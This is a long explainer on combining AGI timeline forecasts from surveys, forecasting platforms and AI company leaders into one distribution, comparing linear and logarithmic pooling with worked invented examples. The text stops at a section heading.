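# How to combine AGI timeline forecasts from surveys, platforms and insiders into one distribution

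## What does it mean to combine AGI forecasts into one distribution?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of the work people do, at least as well as they do it. Forecasts of its arrival from AI researchers, forecasting platforms and the heads of AI companies differ by decades. Someone planning a budget or drafting a law may want to combine them into a single forecast. Statisticians call this forecast aggregation, or opinion pooling. It requires a rule, because "weigh everyone's view" can mean several different calculations that give different answers.

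A *source* here is anything that supplies a forecast for the pool, whether a survey, a platform's aggregate, a panel, a model or one person. Ideally, each source supplies an *arrival distribution*, which is a probability for every possible arrival date plus a probability that AGI never arrives, all adding up to 100%. The *cumulative curve* (in statistics, the cumulative distribution function or CDF) gives the chance that AGI has arrived by each date, found by adding the probabilities up to that date. If a source puts 20% on arrival by the end of 2030 and another 25% on 2031 to 2040, its curve is at 20% at the end of 2030 and 45% at the end of 2040. The curve never falls, and it levels off at 100% minus the chance of "never". The *median date* is when the curve crosses 50%. A person who thinks it 60% likely that AGI never comes has no median date, because their curve never rises above 40%.

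### Forecasts in 2026 and the forms they take

Real sources rarely supply a whole curve. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave only a few points on their curves. Some named the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability, and others named its probability by a given year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treated this as the latest large survey early in 2026, in their RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

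The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts and practised forecasters, answered a more elaborate question in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive this century, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The panel's answer therefore consists of three points on a conditional distribution and a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100.

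Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, expect AGI much earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by an organisation that gives career advice, reports that as of February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The full curve is available for Metaculus. An older snapshot of the question page, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), puts the 25% point in November 2027 and the 75% point in December 2041, with 1.4% left for anything after 2199.

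Lab insiders' forecasts are earlier still, and vaguer. Sarma and colleagues report that leaders of the main AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, or between 2027 and 2030 counting from early 2026, with no probability attached. Some surveys also give only a single date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030, among people who entered a forecasting contest, for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. The same group has since published a probability for one date. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

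### What has to match before pooling

It is tempting to line up 2047, 2050, 2033 and 2029 and start averaging. Three things have to be in order first.

The sources must be forecasting the same event. In the AI Impacts survey, the 50% date was 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, a gap of 69 years. 80,000 Hours sees no good reason for so large a gap, since occupations are bundles of tasks, and suspects that some respondents did not think the questions through. Other questions clearly describe different events. The Metaculus question requires robotic skills but not long projects or new scientific insight. The expert panel's question requires a commercial product that costs at most five times as much as human labour, and it counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half the panel agrees that it has.

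Sarma and colleagues sort such targets into three stages, in which the capability first exists, companies deploy it, and society visibly changes. American factories saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after first adopting it. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on jobs until 2045" could therefore both be right. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people now mean by "timelines", including the first system with a given capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death.

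Even closely related milestones may arrive at different times. Lifland and colleagues forecast both a superhuman AI researcher and the broader AI that could take over all white-collar work, and in their model the first leads quickly to the second. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people who forecast later dates dispute this link. They think the second step may have to wait for data from fields outside AI research. Anyone who pools a forecast of the first milestone as if it were a forecast of the second is therefore assuming that the second follows quickly.

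If the forecasts are about different events, a pooled "50% by 2040" is not the probability of any one of them. One can choose a target event and either shift the other forecasts to fit it, using an explicit guess at the lag, or leave them out, though neither option is fully satisfactory. Forecasters would still disagree about dates even with perfect definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation reach very different conclusions from the same data.

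Forecasts are of the same event only if they also make the same assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a repost of a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Such forecasts cover only the futures in which their assumptions hold. Suppose a source gives a 50% chance of AGI by some date if there is no slowdown, and the person pooling the forecasts thinks a slowdown is 20% likely and would cut that chance to 10%. The figure to include in the pool is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

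The forecasts must also start from the same date. "Within five years" meant 2030 in 2025 and means 2031 in 2026. Forecasts that use calendar years also go out of date, because they assign some probability to years that have since passed. Suppose someone in 2023 gave a 10% chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance of it arriving by 2047. If 2026 ends without AGI, rescaling the remaining 90% to 100% makes the probability of arrival by 2047 (50 − 10) / 90, or about 44%.

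This arithmetic accounts for the passing of time but not for news, which has mattered more lately. In August 2026 the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November all the authors thought it likely to arrive in 2027, mainly because of a report by the evaluation group METR on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. A survey from 2023 predates all of this, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between it and a November 2026 forecast comes from disagreement and how much from the survey's age.

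Finally, each source needs an explicit probability that AGI will never arrive. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick a box for "never". The expert panel's 80% leaves 20% for "not by 2100", which includes both "never" and "after 2100". An executive who says "two to five years" gives no probability for "never", but that doesn't mean the executive is certain AGI will come. When a source omits this probability, whoever combines the forecasts has to estimate it, because otherwise the source would count as a forecast with zero probability of "never".

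### An invented example

The figures below are invented, but loosely modelled on the groups above. They meet all three conditions: they refer to the same event, start from the same date (the end of 2026) and allow for the event never happening.

| Source | By 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | 2041 to 2060 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Platform | 30% | 35% | 22% | 13% |
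| Survey | 8% | 20% | 32% | 40% |

Running totals turn the rows into cumulative curves:

| Source | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| Platform | 30% | 65% | 87% |
| Survey | 8% | 28% | 60% |

The insider's median date falls before the end of 2030, the platform's in the 2030s, and the survey's between 2041 and 2060. The last bin combines any arrival after 2060 with no arrival ever, so the table doesn't show when the survey's curve reaches 75%, or whether it ever does.

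How far apart these sources are depends on the scale. The *odds* of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 80% is odds of 4, 50% is odds of 1 and 20% is odds of 0.25. *Log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, which gives 1.39, 0 and −1.39 for these probabilities. The main reason to use odds is that evidence multiplies them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024), a doctoral thesis on forming beliefs with limited information, gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for the sick as for the healthy. A positive result raises the odds of having the disease from 1/999 to 10/999, which is a probability of about 1%. In log odds, the same step is an addition.

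The platform's 30% chance of AGI by 2030 is closer to the survey's 8% (22 points away) than to the insider's 60% (30 points away). In log odds, the three forecasts are −0.85, −2.44 and 0.41, so the platform is closer to the insider (1.25 away) than to the survey (1.60 away). The two measures differ even more near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% is one point, but it halves the chance of being wrong and is a bigger step in log odds than going from 50% to 60%. A rule that averages probabilities will therefore treat a confident source differently from one that averages log odds.

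### Calibration and scores

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about seventy of every hundred events they give a 70% chance should happen. Checking this takes many resolved questions, and AGI is a single event that has not resolved. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

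Scores measure more than calibration, provided that they reward honesty. The obvious score, which is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, does not. Neyman imagines a friend who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If she reports these probabilities, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, it is 0.70, so she can expect a higher score by exaggerating. Under a *proper scoring rule*, she gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief.

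Two proper rules dominate. The *Brier score* takes the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, outcome by outcome, and counts the total as a penalty. If the day is sunny, the honest forecast costs 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. Over all three kinds of weather she expects to lose 0.46 by being honest and 0.60 by claiming certainty, so the temptation is gone. (For yes/no questions many people count only the gap for "yes", which halves the figure.)

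The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Her 70% for sun scores −0.36 if the sun shines, and her 10% for rain scores −2.30 if it rains. Someone who gave zero to the actual outcome scores minus infinity. The log score penalizes false confidence far more heavily than the Brier score does, so a pooling rule that does well on one can do poorly on the other.

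In the invented example, if AGI arrived in 2035, the insider would get a log score of −1.20, the platform −1.05 and the survey −1.61. The platform would score best, narrowly, but a single arrival date would be weak evidence of which source to trust next time.

### What the pool is for

Some people pool forecasts to summarise opinion. 80,000 Hours puts some weight on every group and concludes that experts see AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, while many think it will take much longer. A pool used this way should reflect what the forecasters believe, so it shouldn't give less weight to researchers who have been wrong before or push the result towards certainty. The spread between the groups matters as much as the middle of the combined distribution.

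A pool that is meant to predict well should be judged by its accuracy under a scoring rule, not by how faithfully it represents anyone's opinion. Sources that have been more accurate in the past can then get more weight, and sources that rely on the same evidence may deserve less weight between them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who are practised forecasters, were among those who predicted the slowest progress, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a maths problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other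 open problems. That is a reason to trust the researchers' later dates less, though not a decisive one, since these forecasts covered benchmarks, revenue and mathematics over a short period, and people who were right about those could still be wrong about AGI.

Other people need a pooled forecast to make a decision, and then the median may hardly matter. 80,000 Hours remarks that if 30% of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of consensus is no reason to board. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, go further and doubt that planners should argue over probabilities at all. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want AGI forecasts to be used the same way, as scenarios to prepare for. That works for deciding which plans to draw up, but splitting a fixed budget between them still requires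 some view of how likely each scenario is.

A precaution that costs $1 million and saves $10 million if AGI arrives by 2030 is worth buying, on average, if the probability of AGI by then is above 10%. In the invented example, it is worth buying under the insider's forecast (60%) and the platform's (30%), but narrowly not under the survey's (8%). The choice of pooling rule matters to this buyer only if one defensible rule gives a probability above 10% and another gives one below it.

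## What happens when the probabilities are averaged?

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average their probabilities. For each event, one multiplies every source's probability by that source's weight and adds up the results:

P(A) = *w*₁P₁(A) + *w*₂P₂(A) + … + *w*ₙPₙ(A)

A weighted average of probabilities, with weights that are zero or more and sum to 1, is called a *linear pool*. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) traces the method back to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace.

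In the invented example, the insider, the platform and the survey gave AGI a 60%, 30% and 8% chance of arriving by 2030. Averaging these with equal weights gives a pooled probability of 32.7%. The same calculation gives 61.0% by 2040 and 81.7% by 2060, which leaves 18.3% for "later or never". If the probability for 2031 to 2040 is spread evenly over those years, the pooled median date is early 2037.

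One high forecast is enough to keep an average high. The insider's 60% contributes 20 points to the pool, so the pool would still be 20% if the other two forecasts for AGI by 2030 were zero. For the buyer, the precaution is worth buying above a 10% chance. If she starts from the survey's 8% and moves just 4% of the weight to the insider, the pool reaches 10.1% and she should buy.

### When averaging is exactly right

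The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* sets out the assumption under which averaging gives the correct answer. It is that one expert's probabilities are calibrated and take account of all available information, the other experts' forecasts add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one, even after seeing the forecasts. Each expert's weight is then the chance that they are the good one. The weighted average, called the linear pool, gives the probability of AGI by 2030 as the insider's weight times 60%, plus the platform's weight times 30%, plus the survey's weight times 8%.

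On this reading, equal weights are a substantive claim. Giving the insider a third of the weight means believing there is a one in three chance that the insider's whole distribution is the right one. A commenter on the post illustrates the problem by imagining ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, so the equally weighted average is about 1 in 100 and a ticket looks like a bargain. The problem is the weights, because nobody thinks there is a 10% chance that the tenth person is right.

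For AGI, the assumption is most plausible when the sources represent rival theories, for example about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to automating other work. It is much less plausible when each source knows something the others don't, as when an insider has seen an unreleased model and an economist has studied how slowly firms adopt new technology. Both are then partly right, and an average can fail to reflect their combined knowledge. The post gives an example in which two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each end up at 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so the combined evidence divides them by nine and the probability should be 10%, but the average is 25%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%.

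Another argument for averaging holds even if no source is right. Suppose we instead picked one source at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and accepted its Brier penalty. For AGI by 2030, the expected penalty (counting only the squared error on "yes") would be 0.499 if AGI arrives and 0.152 if it doesn't. The linear pool's penalties are 0.453 and 0.107, about 0.045 lower in both cases. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) proves that no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. With the log score, the same argument leads to the logarithmic pool, a geometric average whose supporters dispute the case for the linear pool.

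### Probabilities that still add up

The pooled probability of AGI arriving between 2031 and 2040 is 28.3%. This is the average of the sources' figures for those years (30%, 35% and 20%). Subtracting the pooled probability of arrival by the end of 2030 (32.7%) from that by the end of 2040 (61.0%) gives the same result, because the years can be grouped before or after averaging.

Other rules can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one third, as symmetry requires. Averaging the log odds of each event separately gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

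Dietrich and List describe a theorem, proved in the early 1980s, that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools meet two conditions. The first is that the pooled probability of each event depends only on the sources' probabilities for that event, and the second is that the pool adopts any distribution on which all the sources agree. Because linear pools meet the first condition, splitting the later years into finer bins doesn't change the pooled chance of AGI by 2030.

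Each source must keep the same weight for every date. Giving insiders more weight for the next few years and academics more for the longer run can make AGI less likely by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. For example, if the insider had all the weight for 2030 and the survey had all of it for 2040, the pool would give a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 28% chance by 2040.

Dietrich and List conclude that the linear pool can be defended as a fair representation of people's opinions but not as a way of getting at the truth. That seems slightly too strong, because the pool is exactly right when one of the sources is right and we don't know which. Their caution is still warranted when the sources being averaged have different evidence.

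### How disagreement widens the pool

A linear pool is usually wider than its sources. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, split its variance into two parts:

pool's variance = average of the sources' variances + variance of the sources' means

Suppose one source expects AGI in 2032, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and another expects it in 2052, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Their variances are 9 and 100, which average 54.5. Their means are each 10 years from the pooled mean of 2042, which adds another 100. The pool's variance is 154.5, so its standard deviation is 12.4 years, more than either source's. (A distribution that includes "never" has no mean date, so this calculation applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives. In those futures, a source that thinks "never" is likely counts for less.)

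If both distributions are bell-shaped, the pool has two humps, and its mean falls in the dip between them. This shape is reasonable if one source is right, but less so if each has half the evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* gives the example of two people studying the same coin, one of whom sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 heads in a different 100. Averaging their beliefs about the coin's bias gives two humps, but the beliefs of someone who had seen all 200 tosses would have a single hump around 50%.

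### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

The extra width helps if the forecasts are overconfident but does harm if they are calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if at least two of them have nonzero weight. The average is underconfident, meaning that its probabilities stay too close to the overall rate of such events.

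Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. Suppose two forecasters answer many yes/no questions, half of which turn out "yes". On each question, each forecaster gets an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time, and so gives "yes" a probability of 80% or 20%. Both forecasters are calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%, but the answer is "yes" 94% of the time, because each clue multiplies the odds by 4 and the two together multiply them by 16.

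The average can be miscalibrated even when the forecasters don't have separate clues. Suppose the second forecaster sees no clue and always says 50%, which is also calibrated. When the first forecaster says 80%, the average is 65%, but the event still happens 80% of the time.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) explains why averaging forecasts doesn't add up the evidence behind them. The more a calibrated forecaster knows, the further their forecasts move from the overall rate, and the more those forecasts vary from question to question. A rule that collected everyone's information would therefore produce forecasts that varied at least as much as those of the best-informed source. Averaging instead reduces the variation. It cancels random errors well but doesn't accumulate evidence, and the same is true of taking the median. A common remedy is extremizing,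 which moves the pooled probability further from a baseline.

This doesn't contradict the argument for averaging when only one source is right. If each source is right only some of the time, and nobody knows which to believe, the sources can't all be calibrated in the long run. Each is too confident on its own, and averaging corrects for that.

The result also holds for whole distributions. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan proved that a linear pool of calibrated distributions is too wide. Knüppel and Krüger showed that if the sources' variances are right on average, the pool's variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement (the variance of the sources' means). Averaging the means lowers the central forecast's expected squared error by the amount of the disagreement, while pooling raises the stated variance by the same amount.

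It is doubtful whether AGI forecasts meet the condition. If sources state their variances correctly, their disagreement can't exceed their average variance when both are averaged over many forecasts. In the example with 2032 and 2052, the disagreement is 100 and the average variance is 54.5. One case isn't proof, but a gap that large suggests that at least one source is overconfident, and a wider pool would then be an improvement. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools have done well in practice, since real sources are often overconfident.

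An underconfident pool can also be more accurate than any of its sources. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, simulated forecasts of the date of the season's first hard freeze from two sources, each of which had information about a different influence on the date. When the two were equally informative, the linear pool was too wide but still predicted better than either. When one source was much less informative and there were only 20 past years of data to estimate the weights, the better source alone beat every combination method. AGI has no past arrivals, so the weights have to come from judgement or from the sources' records on other questions.

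### How the yearly chance falls while people wait

The linear pool has an odd consequence for forecasts of a date. The *yearly chance* is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before (statisticians call it the hazard or failure rate). Suppose a slow source puts it at 2% every year, a fast source puts it at 20% every year, and they have equal weights.

The pooled forecast gives an 11% chance of AGI in the first year. If that yearly chance stayed the same, the probability of AGI within ten years would be 69%. But the two sources give ten-year probabilities of 18.3% and 89.3%, which average 53.8%. The pooled forecast's yearly chance must therefore fall over time, even though neither source's does.

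This happens because each year without AGI is evidence for the slow source's forecast. The slow source gave an 81.7% chance of ten years without AGI, and the fast source gave 10.7%. If those ten years pass without AGI, we update by multiplying each source's weight by the probability it gave that outcome, then rescaling the weights to total 1. The slow source would then have 88.4% of the weight and the fast source 11.6%. The chance of AGI in the next year would be 0.884 × 2% + 0.116 × 20%, or about 4.1%.

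| Years without AGI | Weight of the fast source | Pool's chance for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 26.6% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Engineers have known of this effect for decades. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted 2000), Proschan examined air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jets. Each plane had a constant failure rate, but the rates differed between planes. In the pooled data, the failure rate appeared to fall over time because the systems still running after a long time came disproportionately from planes with low rates.

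The chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, can fall over time in the pooled forecast even if it rises in every source's own forecast. People who expect AI progress to speed up might give such rising forecasts. *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates* (Finkelstein and Esaulova, 2005) describes a mixed batch of miniature light bulbs whose failure rate rose at first and then fell towards zero. A falling yearly chance in a pooled AGI forecast therefore doesn't show that anyone expects AGI to become harder to build.

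This effect is easy to lose by accident. Someone who consults the same two sources again after ten years will hear 2% and 20%, and averaging them equally will bring her back to 11%. Neyman and Roughgarden note that the linear pool is not "externally Bayesian", which means that updating each source before averaging can give a different answer from averaging first and then updating. The two answers agree only if the weights change too. If the weights stay fixed, an insider who says "within three years" every year keeps the same influence even as those forecasts fail.

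Other evidence can move the weights in the opposite direction. A fast source that predicted the recent progress Todd describes should gain weight over a slow source that didn't.

The same reasoning works with more than two possible rates. If every constant yearly chance between 0% and 100% gets equal weight, the chance of success in the next year after *n* years without success is 1/(*n* + 2), which is known as Laplace's rule. This chance starts at 50% and falls to 8.3% after ten years. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies a more flexible family of such rules to AGI, using the failure to develop it by 2020 to estimate its probability in later years. The results depend partly on how easy AGI seemed before anyone had tried to build it, and on the date chosen to start counting failures.

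## What happens when the distributions are multiplied together?

The main alternative to adding weighted probabilities is to multiply them. For a single yes/no event, one converts each source's probability to odds, raises the odds to the power of the source's weight, and multiplies the results. With three equally weighted sources, this gives the geometric mean of the odds, which is the cube root of their product. Averaging the log odds gives the same answer, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. Statisticians call this rule the *logarithmic* or *geometric pool*.

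In the invented example, the sources' probabilities of AGI by 2030 are 60%, 30% and 8%, or odds of 1.5, 0.43 and 0.087. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.38, so the pooled probability is 27.7%, compared with 32.7% in the linear pool.

A single high forecast raises the result less in the logarithmic pool than in the linear pool. Moving 4% of the weight from the survey to the insider took the buyer past her 10% threshold in the linear pool, but it gets her only to 8.9% in the logarithmic pool. The insider would need about 9% of the weight there to take her past the threshold.

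### From one event to a whole distribution

An arrival distribution has more than two possible outcomes, so the rule works bin by bin:

P(bin) = *c* × P₁(bin)^*w*₁ × P₂(bin)^*w*₂ × … × Pₙ(bin)^*w*ₙ

The factor *c* rescales the results so that they total 100%. For "by 2030", the cube root of 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.08 is 24.3%. The same calculation gives 27.6%, 17.8% and 10.1% for the other three bins. These total only 79.8%, because a geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average wherever the sources disagree. Dividing each figure by 0.798 gives 30.5% by 2030, 34.6% for 2031 to 2040, 22.3% for 2041 to 2060 and 12.7% for "later or never".

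If the sources supply smooth curves, the same formula applies to the height of each curve (its density) at each date. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) points out that the result is a proper distribution only if the product can be rescaled to total 1. "Never" has no date, so it stays a separate outcome, pooled in the same way before everything is rescaled together.

Multiplying the distributions bin by bin gives a 30.5% chance of AGI by 2030, but pooling the odds of that one event gave 27.7% with the same sources and weights. Neither calculation contains a mistake.

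| Rule | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 32.7% | 61.0% | 81.7% |
| Logarithmic pool of the four bins | 30.5% | 65.0% | 87.3% |
| Logarithmic pool of each date separately | 27.7% | 65.1% | 88.8% |

The gap arises because the two calculations treat the years after 2030 differently. Pooling the single event puts everything after 2030 in one bin, to which the sources assign 40%, 70% and 92%, with a geometric mean of 63.6%. Pooling the three later bins separately gives geometric means that add up to only 55.5%, because the sources also disagree about how to divide the probability among those bins. The geometric mean for "by 2030" is 24.3% in both calculations, but rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% raises it to 27.7% in the first and 30.5% in the second.

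Pettigrew and Weisberg therefore define the pool only relative to a chosen way of dividing up the possibilities. Dietrich and List apply it to complete descriptions of how the world might turn out, then add up the results to get the probability of any broader event. For dates, that suggests using the finest bins the sources can supply. As the bins shrink, the result approaches the one given by the density formula. But "never" can also be split, for example into "AGI is impossible" and "civilisation collapses first", and this lowers its pooled probability if the sources disagree about the reasons.

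This is one of the main complaints in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. A commenter had suggested rescaling probabilities that don't add up to 100%. The reply was that the probability of an event would then depend on which other questions people happen to ask. Worse, the change is predictable, because asking the three sources to break down the years after 2030 can raise the pooled chance of AGI by 2030 but never lower it. If a forecaster knows that a follow-up question can only raise the number, the first number was too low.

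### Zeros and confident sources

Suppose the insider decides that AGI will certainly arrive by 2060, and moves the 2% on "later or never" into the 2041–2060 period. The linear pool's probability for "later or never" barely changes, from 18.3% to 17.7%. In the logarithmic pool, it falls from 12.7% to zero, even though the survey still gives it 40%, because any product that includes a zero is zero. Giving the insider less weight doesn't help unless the weight is zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

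A probability close to zero has much of the same effect as zero. If the insider assigns 0.01% to "later or never", the pooled probability is 2.4%. So when an executive says nothing about "never", whoever combines the forecasts has to guess a number, and that guess largely determines the pooled answer.

If one source is certain that AGI will arrive by 2030 and another is certain that it won't, multiplying their probabilities gives zero for every outcome, and the results can't be rescaled into a distribution. Dietrich and List avoid this problem by admitting only sources that give every outcome a probability above zero. Surveys do have this problem, because some respondents answer 0% or 100%.

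A near-veto is sometimes useful. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and assigns the beds probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. Another looks under the second bed, sees nothing, and assigns 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Taken together, their observations mean the monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The linear pool gives that bed only 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%.

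The example works because both experts have good reason for their very low numbers. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) makes the same point with forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, which pool to about 3% logarithmically and 25% linearly. If the first forecaster is calibrated, 0.1% reflects very strong evidence, while 50% may reflect none. The paper also studies how to learn the sources' weights from experience when the pool is judged by its log score. It proves that if the sources are calibrated, a method can guarantee results close to those of the best fixed weights. The guarantee still holds with some miscalibration, as long as no source understates a probability by more than a fixed factor. Without any such limit on miscalibration, no method can guarantee this, because one tiny probability for something that then happens can lower the pool's score by more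 than it can ever recover.

Confidence matters just as much when no source comes near zero. Suppose one source's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and another's is centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 12 years. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) explains that bell curves can be combined by combining their means and variances. In the logarithmic pool, each source's influence on the combined centre is proportional to its weight divided by its variance. The variances here are 9 and 144, so if the sources have equal weights, the first has 16 times the influence of the second.

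| | Centre | Standard deviation | Chance of AGI after 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 2030 | 3 years | almost zero |
| Second source | 2050 | 12 years | 66% |
| Linear pool | 2040 | 13.3 years | 33% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2031.2 | 4.1 years | 0.04% |

The logarithmic pool has a single peak, close to the confident source. If that source's confidence is justified, this is sensible, because a vague forecast shouldn't shift a precise one by ten years. If the confident source should have had a standard deviation of 12 years, like the other source, the pool should have been centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 12 years. We can't tell which is the case from the forecasts alone, so the result depends heavily on stated confidence that is hard to verify.

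### Averaging evidence or adding it

Evidence adds up in log odds. Neyman therefore observes that if the sources all started from the same probability, pooling them by averaging their log odds gives the view of an imaginary expert whose evidence is of average strength.

In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, two people each toss the same coin 100 times, and one sees 70 heads while the other sees 30. If both started with no view about the coin's bias, the logarithmic pool of their beliefs is what someone would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The pool has a single, correctly centred peak, but it reflects only half of the 200 tosses.

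Raising each source's probabilities to the power of 1 instead of one half restores the missing half, and the pool then multiplies the distributions outright. Dietrich and List call this *multiplicative pooling*. They recommend it when each source has information that the others lack, and the logarithmic pool when the sources have the same information but interpret it differently. In the example with bell curves, multiplying outright leaves the centre near 2031 but cuts the standard deviation to 2.9 years, so the combined forecast is narrower than either source's.

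That extra confidence is unwarranted when the sources have already learned from one another. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who each toss a coin, multiply their beliefs together, then toss and multiply again. One sees heads and then tails, and the other sees tails twice. They end up with the beliefs they would hold after seeing two heads in six tosses, although they saw one head in four, because the first two tosses were counted twice. If each distribution is raised to the power of one half before multiplying, the pool understates the amount of data but keeps the proportion of heads right.

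### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose a new result doubles the odds of AGI by 2030, and all three sources agree that it does. If they update first, their forecasts become 75%, 46.2% and 14.8%, and the logarithmic pool of these is 43.3%. Pooling their old forecasts gives 27.7%, and doubling the pooled odds also gives 43.3%. The linear pool gives 45.3% when the update comes before pooling and 49.2% when it comes after.

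A pool is *externally Bayesian* if updating and then pooling always gives the same answer as pooling and then updating. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit Madansky with naming this property in 1964. The logarithmic pool has this property because of how it combines the sources' updates. New evidence multiplies each source's probability for an outcome by the same factor *L*, before rescaling. The pool raises each source's factor to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which gives *L* again because the weights total 1.

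Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only rule for densities that has this property. Without those conditions, other rules also have it, including pools whose weights depend on the forecasts. Dietrich and List make a practical argument for the property: without it, someone can shift the pooled forecast by choosing whether to release news before or after the forecasts are pooled.

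The argument applies only to evidence that forecasters in every source interpret the same way. METR's report on Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts a lot, but an economist who doubts that research progress leads quickly to wider automation might reasonably have changed their forecast less.

The logarithmic pool also has a drawback, which is that a source keeps its influence even when events count against it. In the earlier example, two sources put the yearly chance of AGI at 2% and 20%. In the linear pool, ten years without AGI moved most of the weight to the slow source, and the yearly chance fell from 11% to 4.1%. In the logarithmic pool, the yearly chance stays at 11.5%, because the chance of getting through any one year without AGI is always the geometric mean of the sources' 98% and 80%, which is 88.5%. Asking the sources again after ten years and pooling their new answers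 also gives 11.5%, so the pool is consistent. But the fast source has as much influence as before, even though it gave those ten years without AGI a probability of only 10.7%.

Supporters of averaging see this as a reason not to want external Bayesianity, since evidence about AGI is usually also evidence about who forecasts AGI well. One can cut the fast source's weight by hand, but then the order of pooling and updating matters again.

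### Each score has its own pool

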